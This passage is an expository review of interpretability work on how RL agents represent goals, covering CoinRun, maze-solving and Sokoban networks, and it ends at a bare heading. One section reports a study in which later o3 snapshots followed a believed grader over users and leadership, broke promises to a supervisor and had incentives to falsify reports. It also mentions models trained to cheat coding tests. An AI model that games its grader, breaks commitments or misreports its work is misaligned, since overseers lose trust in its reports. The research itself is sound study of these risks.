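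Jacob Hilton, first author of the earlier study, replied in a comment on the post. He had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he saw several problems with the attribution results. The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the player's speed in the corner of the image, while the altered levels came from a slightly different version that doesn't. The coin was therefore not the only unfamiliar thing about the images, which the team had not realised. The team had also used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to measure their contributions. A coin direction might still have contributed to the value estimate on those levels, but too weakly for the method to select it. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring their contributions on altered ones. Even a real drop in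 the coin direction's contribution would have two possible explanations, because the earlier layers might detect the coin less strongly or the later layers might give it less weight.

These doubts matter to anyone who hopes to use the critic to locate a particular place in the network. They do not affect the comparison of 950 images, which used the critic's output directly.

Such a search can still find something the actor uses. Hilton and colleagues edited the weights to make the agent blind to the buzzsaws that one of their directions detected. The agent then died on buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other deaths hardly changed. When the buzzsaws themselves were made invisible, the original network died on them in 32% of levels, so the edited one must have had other ways of detecting them. But a buzzsaw detector is part of perception, so the actor and critic can both rely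 on it and still rank outcomes differently.

### When actor and critic have separate networks

Some agents have a completely separate network for the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares this design with a shared network. It estimates the mutual information between the agents' internal representations and several quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The table gives the change in these estimates from a shared network to separate ones, for PPO agents on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun.

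| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Their example of an assembly line helps explain the pattern. An agent inspects parts one by one and accepts or rejects each. To act perfectly, the actor only needs to distinguish situations where it should accept from those where it should reject. A critic that forecasts the total reward also needs other information, such as how many parts are left. A separate critic can therefore contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to the actor's choices, and a map of its layers would be a poor guide to the actor's.

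The rise in return information in the separate actor is more surprising, because that network isn't trained to predict return. A probe for return might well succeed on an actor with no critic attached, but the actor may not use the information. The return is also calculated from the training reward, so on ordinary CoinRun levels the measured return information would be as high in a network that tracked the wall as in one that tracked the coin.

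Even a separate critic influences the actor, because its estimates help train the actor. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's own predictions easier, which affects how the agent explores. These effects remain in the actor's weights if the critic is removed after training.

### Calculating which goals fit the behaviour

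An investigator can also ignore the critic and calculate which goals best explain the agent's actions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this with Bayes' rule. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device is a table that gives an action for each immediate context, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent has a goal, and at each step it takes one of the best actions for that goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If M_d is the average probability of the observed path over all devices, and M_g the average over all goals, then with equal prior odds

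P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The same calculation gives a posterior probability for each goal, in proportion to how probable it makes the path. Suppose there are four possible moves, exactly one of which is best at each step. Averaged over all values of ε, a path of T moves, k of them best for goal u, has probability

π_u = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k moves out of T. If all ten moves of a path are best for reaching a red balloon, this is 1/11. If only five of them are best for reaching a green balloon, it is about 1.5 in a million, so red comes out ahead by roughly 61,000 to 1. But if a blue balloon lies further along the same route, all ten moves are best for blue as well, and the calculation gives red and blue the same probability.

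Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. When the object moved in circles, the calculation strongly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. On one path the object turned away from the magenta balloon early, but the calculation could not identify which other balloon it was heading for until the routes diverged.

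For the later version of the CoinRun paper, Orseau applied the method to four kinds of path on a 20 × 20 grid. The paths came from simple rules rather than trained networks. In the table, a lower number in the two middle columns means a better explanation of the path.

| Path | −log M_g (agent) | −log M_d (device) | P(agent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
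| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. But P(agent) is the same for the right goal and the wrong one, so distinguishing them requires the posterior over individual goals, which can only include goals someone has listed. Here the list contained every accessible square plus the movable goal. Koch and colleagues point out that for most problems it is hard to define a useful prior over goals, and that the computation soon becomes intractable. It requires finding the best action in every state for every candidate goal, which is easy with 400 squares but infeasible with all the images CoinRun can produce.

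A high P(agent) is also not evidence that the network contains a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays strong Go without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

A later measure gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a choice between two descriptions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a possible goal, find the soft-optimal policy for it that best predicts the agent's actions, and calculate how much better its predictions are than uniform guessing. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the score for "get the cheese" is

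0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69.

One of their experiments shows a problem with inferring goals this way. In a small grid, they gradually enlarged the area that brought reward and computed the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell as the task became easier. But the policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares still predicted it well. Behaviour that is optimal for the training objective can therefore look more like pursuit of a different goal.

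MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score can be misleadingly low if researchers don't measure the outcome the agent is optimizing for. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering the network could avoid both problems, though in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more tractable.

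### Goals left over from earlier training

These calculations need a list of candidate goals, which the agent's training history can help to supply. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Twelve agents had one goal throughout. The other 96 learned one goal, such as a red cross, and then trained for the same length of time on another. Brown and Young then gave each of the 108 agents a choice between two objects, in 276 pairings that included a new colour and two new shapes.

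Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. This shows consistency in the networks' choices, but the researchers computed the scores, and the networks themselves might contain no such numbers.

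Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preference for the first goal's features, even when the second goal did not share them. If the goals shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger, and the agent learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences a lot. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in the CoinRun paper an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem, so testing the network in question is better than relying on a general rule about which features agents prefer.

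These findings give another reason to distrust the critic. In the second stage, the critic is trained on a target that contains no reward for the first goal, so its output could stop rising near that goal while the actor still goes there. An investigator should therefore test for every goal the network has trained on, including those from much earlier stages.

Brown and Young then predicted preferences from the training history alone. Their predictive model simulates how training changes a few hidden variables that determine an agent's choices. It predicted the choices well, even for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. But the variables are part of the predictive model, and finding counterparts for them in a network would take a separate search.

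### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic one, scores a language model's answers. The model might learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both goals produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two goals by changing the model's beliefs.

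Telling a model in the prompt what the grader rewards can be enough to test for reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the project, describes a model that is asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contains a stray block of text about a grader that rewards even ones. The model answers 4. But capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test, and one followed the user's request because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so.

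The team therefore put the beliefs into the weights. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both then solve the same programming tasks, and the measure is

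gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them − rate when the grader wants loops.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the other party. The test requires the two parties to disagree. In early experiments, when the documents mentioned only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree, and started using them.

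Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late in training, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was not uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main task sets.

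In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. A similar difference appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

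The team also tested the method on models with known tendencies. It correctly identified the tendencies of models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The result was less clear for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four task sets. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had taught two other models to cheat on coding tests. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

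This is good evidence that the late o3 snapshot's learned objective acts as a pointer to the grader's approval, with the model's beliefs about the grader determining what it pursues. It does not settle whether the model pursues that approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, because both would produce the same gap. The evidence about the effect of training comes from a single run. The team also had to adjust the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, it might not have absorbed the beliefs.

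### From rival goals to a search inside the network

Behavioural tests supply situations in which rival goals predict different actions, which makes them useful for recording a network's activations. In a CoinRun level with the coin on the left and a permeable wall at the end, a coin signal should peak early, a wall signal should peak just before the wall, and a progress signal should keep rising beyond it. The actor carries on through the wall, so researchers would edit the progress signal first. Researchers can similarly give the paired language models the same task and compare their activations where their answers differ.

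Behavioural tests cannot show where in the network the signal is. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input but moves what each unit represented to the other's position. Behavioural tests also cannot establish that the signal exists, since reflexes alone could produce the same actions.

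## Target locations inside maze-solving networks

Several teams have looked inside networks trained on another game from the CoinRun study. A mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks on 100,000 mazes each. The cheese was always on the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 block for the second, and so on up to 15 × 15. In the test mazes, the cheese could be anywhere.

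Each network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Its input at each step is a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector outputs a grid, called a channel, that coarsely maps where its pattern occurs in the maze.

### Which locations the later layers keep

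A mouse that reaches the cheese without wrong turns must be using the cheese's location. Colognese reasoned in 2023 that the layers that choose the action should therefore keep the target's location in a readable form, while the locations of irrelevant objects fade. Colognese could not determine which layers choose the action, and assumed they were in the middle and towards the end of the network.

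Colognese trained probes on most of the convolutional layers of three networks: one that goes to the cheese, one that goes to the top-right corner, and an untrained one with random weights. As predicted, probes on the later layers of the cheese-seeking network located the cheese most accurately. Probes also beat chance on the untrained network, probably because convolutions roughly preserve positions in the image and the network's shortcut connections carry earlier activations forward.

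A second experiment added a red gem, which the cheese-seeking network did not need to track. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese and the mouse well but the gem poorly. Difficulty in the raw image alone does not explain this difference. The gem was harder to locate there than the cheese, but the mouse was harder still. Probes located the gem about as well in the untrained network as in the cheese-seeking one.

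Colognese then turned the result into a simple test for goals. The test records the network's activations in 1,500 mazes, trains a probe for each candidate object, and predicts that the network is pursuing the object with the highest score. It correctly predicted cheese rather than gem. However, someone has to supply the list of candidates and leave out the mouse, because the mouse's location also scores highly. The test can't distinguish a network that seeks cheese from one that avoids it. It also failed for the top-right corner, because probes could read that corner's position from every network.

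Probe scores measure how easily a probe of a given kind can extract the answer from a layer, which a commenter called usable information. Colognese had at first described the scores as a proxy for mutual information, but accepted the commenter's correction. The network computes its activations from the image alone, so no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the image does, and a score that rises from one layer to the next cannot reflect a gain in information. A low score for the gem means that this kind of probe could not find the gem's location. A later layer might still hold the location in a form that the rest of the network can read.

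### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues chose the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 block, because it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the routes to the two places forked and the cheese lay outside its training region. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the top-right square, more steps from the fork, or farther from the fork in a straight line.

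The influence of straight-line distance is odd because an agent that discounts future reward should respond only to the number of steps. Turner, who supervised the project, had predicted this influence from shard theory, but the evidence for it is mixed. The step count and straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese are strongly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. In some regressions on a second set of mazes, straight-line distance added nothing. When the team repeated the analysis on thirteen of the networks, straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. In all thirteen, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was farther from the corner.

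This last effect can be large. In one maze that Mini and colleagues describe, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese near the corner, but in another it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. The team looked at these channels while moving the cheese around and found eleven that tracked it. Channel 55, for example, has positive values where the cheese is and negative values elsewhere. Setting this channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go to the cheese, with no other visible effect.

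If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, swapping in their activations from another maze should redirect the mouse when the cheese is in a different place in that maze, and change nothing when it is in the same place. Mini and colleagues measured the effect of such swaps in two ways.

| Channels swapped | What they measured | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
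| The eleven | How often the most likely action at the fork changed (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| The eleven | Average change in action probabilities over all squares (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | Average change in action probabilities over all squares (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first row is good evidence that the cheese location encoded in these channels affects the choice of route. The second row is weaker evidence than the team expected. Most squares in a maze are corridors where the mouse has little to decide, so averaging over all of them dilutes any effect. This dilution doesn't explain why swapping these channels while preserving the cheese's location still changed the probabilities by 0.88%, more than swapping eleven others did. Either these channels also carry other information about the maze, or the team happened to choose channels that strongly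 affect behaviour whatever they contain.

When the swapped activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that location. But it usually went to the top right even if the cheese in the source maze was at the bottom right, just as it often ignores real cheese in distant places.

The team could also redirect the mouse by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the grid corresponding to some square of the maze, and the mouse often went towards that square. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, took the direct route from the start to each possible target, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps:

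P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695, with a value of +1.0 in each edited channel. These are probabilities per step. On a ten-step route, 0.647 per step gives the mouse about a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target without a wrong move or pause, and 0.695 gives about 2.6%. The mouse could still arrive after a mistake, so these figures understate how often it reaches the target. Turner roughly guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right.

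Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have ways of locating cheese that are outside the eleven channels, or at least that such simple edits don't reproduce.

### Location or worth

Mini and colleagues described their result as the first internal goal representation located in a trained policy network. A commenter on the original post asked why they called channel 55 part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" and not simply its belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that by motivation he meant the whole chain of computation that leads the mouse to a place determined by the cheese's position. On this definition, a channel that supplies the location is part of the motivation, and no single step has to resemble wanting. The commenter answered that editing beliefs would not give reliable control over a more intelligent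 agent with complicated plans. Turner agreed and said that such control was not his main interest.

Turner's definition is reasonable, but a reward or value signal would also have to indicate how good it would be to reach the cheese, and the evidence suggests that the channels don't.

The cheese vector is the difference between the network's middle-layer activations on a maze with the cheese present and on the same maze with it absent. Subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse ignore the cheese in most mazes. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse behave incoherently instead, so the vector's effect was not general damage. Adding the vector did not change the probability that the mouse headed for the cheese, even in mazes where it normally ignored the cheese and there was plenty of room for an increase. This is evidence against the vector representing how much the mouse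 wanted cheese, since adding it should then have made the mouse keener. A vector taken from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The simplest explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place, while adding it repeats information about the cheese that the later layers already have. This explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector did not produce the same behavior as removing the cheese.

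A later study of the same network, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), provides more direct evidence. In mazes without inner walls, cheese changed the mouse's direction only when the mouse was fairly near. Yet at any distance, a probe could detect whether the maze contained cheese from a single activation at the layer with the eleven channels. The cheese also changed this layer's activations by nearly the same amount however close the mouse was. A signal of how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse should have faded with distance, as the attraction did.

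In later layers, the change did depend on distance. It was greatest in the fully connected layer just before the critic head, and had mostly disappeared when the mouse was about four squares diagonally from the cheese. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* interprets this layer as the main place where the network encodes the value of being near cheese. That is possible, but a larger change could equally reflect nearness itself, or the mouse becoming surer of its next move. A probe could read the distance between mouse and cheese from the middle layer onwards, so later layers had the information needed for any of these. The layer also feeds the critic head, so the change may be used only for the critic's forecast.

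Testing whether an activation acts as a score requires changing its strength without changing its location, and the hand edits to channel 55 come closest to this. The team tuned the size of the edit on one maze, so strength evidently matters to some extent. But a stronger activation might only mark the location more clearly. A better test would place two activations in the same maze, at equally accessible locations, and vary their relative strengths. If the mouse's preference shifted smoothly from one location to the other, activation strength would be acting at least partly as a score.

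Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for a value score directly in 2024, in agents that play the table-tennis game Pong. What is good for one player is equally bad for the other, so a probe for value should satisfy

v(player 1's view) = −v(player 2's view).

They trained probes to find directions in the activations that obeyed this rule, and added a loss term to prevent the trivial answer of zero everywhere. The method needs no examples labelled with the correct value. In the late layers of the critic, the probes found something like value. In the separate actor network, they found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These also reverse when the players exchange views, so they satisfy the rule as well as value does. Probes trained with the critic's outputs as labels could recover value from the actor, but the actor may not use that information. The critic also estimated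 value poorly in this game, since its estimate stayed nearly flat until the ball had passed a player. The project was exploratory and the team judged the probes by eye, but it shows that a probe meant to find value can easily find a location instead when the two are correlated.

### The corner goal

The eleven channels track the cheese, which the network was rewarded for reaching in training. This network misgeneralised by going to the corner, so a search for its unintended goal should look for whatever makes the mouse go there. The channels clearly fail one of the four criteria for a candidate signal, which is that it follows the learned goal, because they keep tracking the cheese while the mouse walks away from it.

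Mini and colleagues did find a way to strengthen the attraction to the corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could reach a higher point on the right, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. The team suggested that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises this priority. But the two mazes differ in their walls, so the vector might instead signal to later layers that a path leads up there. The vector also covers all 32,768 activations of the layer, and neither the paper nor its appendices identify a set of channels for the corner like the eleven for the cheese.

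*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other, to find channels whose activity changes. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was strongly active when the way led up, and channel 73 when it led right. When the cheese was in its training region, high activity in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese lay upwards, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of the mazes where channel 121 was highly active, but up was usually not the way to the cheese.

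The author then modified channel 121 and ran the network in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. The difference is too large to be chance, so the channel contributes to the wrong turns. But this doesn't show that the channel represents the top-right corner, because the mouse starts at the bottom left, and any edit that weakens a push upwards should help it reach the bottom right. The channel seems to direct the mouse's next step, and it's still unknown what activates it on the way to the top-right corner.

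The network may not store the corner as a target location. If it did, the mouse should head for the corner from every square of a maze with no cheese and no inner walls. In *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, the mouse did so only near the edges and other corners, and moved in no consistent direction in the middle. An empty maze is unlike anything in training, so the network may have failed to detect the mouse's position. But a collection of habits, such as "follow this kind of corridor upwards", would produce the same behaviour.

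A simple habit of going up does not fully explain the network's behaviour, however. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a network from this family in a maze where going left led towards the top right and going up did not. It chose left with a probability of 96%. They also tested whether the network heads for the corner as a step towards the cheese. When they placed the mouse in the corner, the network gave less than 10% probability to moving towards the cheese, which counts against that idea. Each test used a single maze, but the results suggest that the network takes the layout into account when it heads for the corner.

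### Several goals or one evaluation

Turner interprets the network as having several goals that different contexts activate, with cheese having more influence in situations like those where it brought reward in training. He argues that "go to the top-right block" can't be the whole learned objective, because the cheese could be on any square of the block and reaching the block earned nothing. In some test mazes, the network went neither to the cheese nor to the corner. The team also found signs of several separate cheese-seeking mechanisms. Editing channel 42 attracted the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 55 worked more widely, and an attribution method suggested that later layers use the two channels very differently.

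A simpler reading is that the network compares its options with one evaluation, and that distance is among the inputs. The regression itself has this form. It predicts the choice from

log(P(cheese) / P(not cheese)) = b₀ − b₁D₁ − b₂D₂ − b₃D₃,

where the Ds are the three distances. A network that gave each destination a single score, lowered it with distance and usually chose the higher one would produce data that fit this formula. So would a network in which a cheese goal and a corner goal each push with a strength that depends on the context. The 82.4% accuracy therefore doesn't favour either reading. Separate channels for cheese in different places don't settle it either, since they could all feed one evaluation.

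The two readings differ in what happens when cheese and corner compete. If the network uses one evaluation, some part of it should represent how attractive a destination is, whether cheese or corner. An experimenter could take mazes where the upper branch of a fork leads to the cheese, move the cheese closer, and find the activations that change as the mouse comes to prefer that branch. They could then copy this change into mazes where the upper branch leads to the corner and there is no cheese. If the mouse then prefers the corner more strongly, the activations carry a score that both destinations share. If the change has no effect, or makes the mouse act as though cheese were present, it belongs to a separate cheese mechanism.

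Channel 121 would pass this test without scoring any destination, because it pushes the mouse up regardless of what lies there. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the test with the fork turned, so that the same destination requires a different first step. A score should still favor that destination after the turn, rather than the original direction. The experimenter would also have to measure before the final layer, because even a purely reflexive policy has action preferences at its output.

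*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a remake of the maze, with the cheese usually in the top-left corner, to study how a change in training can prevent the wrong goal from forming. Brown and Young found that one score per object predicts most of an agent's choices, which fits well with a single evaluation. But they averaged each choice over 100 mazes with the objects in random places, so the effects of distance that Turner relies on would largely have cancelled out. A network with several competing mechanisms could produce equally consistent averages.

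Testing either reading requires studying the layers after the eleven channels, where the network turns a location into a tendency to approach it. In 2023, Mini and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the channels. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues listed Mini and colleagues' work among studies that find what a network represents but do not analyse the algorithm it has learned.

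## A value-like signal traced through the weights of a Sokoban network

Researchers found activations in the maze networks that mark the cheese, but they did not find how the later layers turn that mark into a route. In a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have traced this step through the weights, and part of the mechanism works much like a score.

Sokoban takes place on a small grid of floor and walls. The player must push four boxes onto four target squares by walking into the boxes, and cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner therefore stays there, so a single move can make a level unsolvable. During training, the network receives a reward of +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for removing one, +10 for completing the level and −0.1 for every step, with a discount of γ = 0.97.

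Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, in 2019. It has no built-in game model or search procedure. Its three convolutional layers have a memory that lasts from one step to the next, and they run three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Every layer has 32 channels, each a map with one number per square of the level. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a version with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels. It solves 99.3% of new levels of the same kind.

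### Evidence of a plan

Guez and colleagues found that the network solved more levels if they showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network had also learned to gain such time itself, by often walking the player in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When the researchers made the network wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network's next 30 moves were unchanged in at least 60% of levels.

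More computation doesn't necessarily mean planning, though. A reader commenting on *Pacing outside the box RNNs learn to plan in Sokoban*, a post about these findings, asked whether the network might use the time to extract more complicated features of the current position, as a deeper network without memory would.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a similar network. They trained linear probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Over the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the network had extra ticks.

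The team then tried to replace one plan with another. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which the player could push a box along a short route or a long one. The network normally chose the short route. They edited the activations so that the probes would classify the short route as never used and the long one as begun. The player then took the long route in 90–99% of cases in the first set, depending on the layer, and pushed the box along the long route in 56–81% of cases in the second. Edits of similar size based on random probes succeeded in 28–34% and 4–32% of cases, respectively.

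This shows that the network stores a plan and acts on it, but not that it scores plans. As evidence of scoring, Bush and colleagues offer examples, such as a decoded route that heads into a blocked passage and then changes to a longer one that works. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, an early talk on the Sokoban project, Garriga-Alonso had hypothesised that the network evaluates candidate plans and that probes could detect these evaluations. The 2024 team looked for such evaluations, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value.

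Several of the same researchers reached a different conclusion after examining the network's weights. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reported a mechanism that builds competing paths and selects among them.

### How a path forms

The team examined all 96 channels and labelled most by hand. Fifty-nine are path channels, whose activations mark future moves. A high activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. Some channels represent moves within about the next ten steps and others represent later moves, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

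The network's input layers create the first activations at the boxes, the targets and the player, and paths begin as fragments there. Kernels then lengthen the fragments. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a channel's value on one square from the values around it. In a "box right" channel, an active square activates the next square to the right, which extends the path forward from the box. Other kernels extend paths backward from the target. Weaker kernels let a path turn, for example by passing activation from a "right" channel to a "down" channel. Each kernel covers only 3 × 3 squares, so a path grows by one square per operation.

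Obstacles contribute negative activation, which the same kernels pass back along the path. In one 20 × 20 level, the path growing backward from the target reached a junction and went straight on, because the weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning. It turned at one wall and then ran into another. Negative activation spread back toward the junction and weakened this branch, while the other branch grew until it joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the network planned a path through the wall.

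When paths in different directions share a square, the channels for near-term moves suppress one another until one direction remains. The player's channels copy the remaining box path, shifted by one square because the player pushes from behind, and add a route to the box. Four more channels isolate the move at the player's current square, and another four spread it across the map as input to the output layer.

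### Two equally good paths

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the competition with a box that can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths are visible by the second tick, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar activations on the box's square. Each channel reinforces itself and inhibits the other, but "down" reinforces itself slightly more. Four ticks later, "down" has won on that square, and the other path fades.

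A simplified calculation shows how so small a bias can settle the choice. Let d and r be the activations of "down" and "right" on the box's square, both starting at 0.5. In each round, they become

d′ = 1.6d − 0.5r and r′ = 1.5r − 0.5d,

with any result below 0 set to 0 and any above 1 set to 1. The weights are invented, and the network's real update is more complicated.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
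| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 |

With these weights, "down" wins even if it starts at 0.48, so the option with the higher initial activation can lose. In the real network, removing the kernels between the two channels ended the competition, and both paths stayed active.

### Tests of the mechanism

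To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one step to the next, the team replaced their contents with what the network would have computed from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. This erased anything the channels had built up over earlier steps. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because replacing more channels might do more damage, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The plan seems to be mainly in the path channels, but the 10.5% loss is not negligible, and the researchers could not work out what 21 of the other 37 channels do.

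They also edited channels to make the player take a different action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves.

| What they edited | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Next move, spread across the map | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and player paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Player paths | 53.2% |
| Box paths, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Player paths, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

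Editing the channels directly worked better than using the earlier probes. For box paths the advantage was small, and each figure has a margin of error of more than two points. The player's paths scored lower partly because they affect the next move only when the player is not pushing a box. High scores in this test are poor evidence of a value signal, because the two most effective groups of channels hold only the next move.

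Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same inhibition between directions. In the main network, this inhibition appeared within the first 1% of training. Networks with other designs also form plans, and the 2024 team found a plan even in a network without memory. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied Bush and colleagues' probes to other recurrent Sokoban networks and interpreted the results as a sign that a shallower network plans less before each move but catches up over the next few moves. Such probes reveal the plan but not how the network selects it.

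### A score that ignores path length

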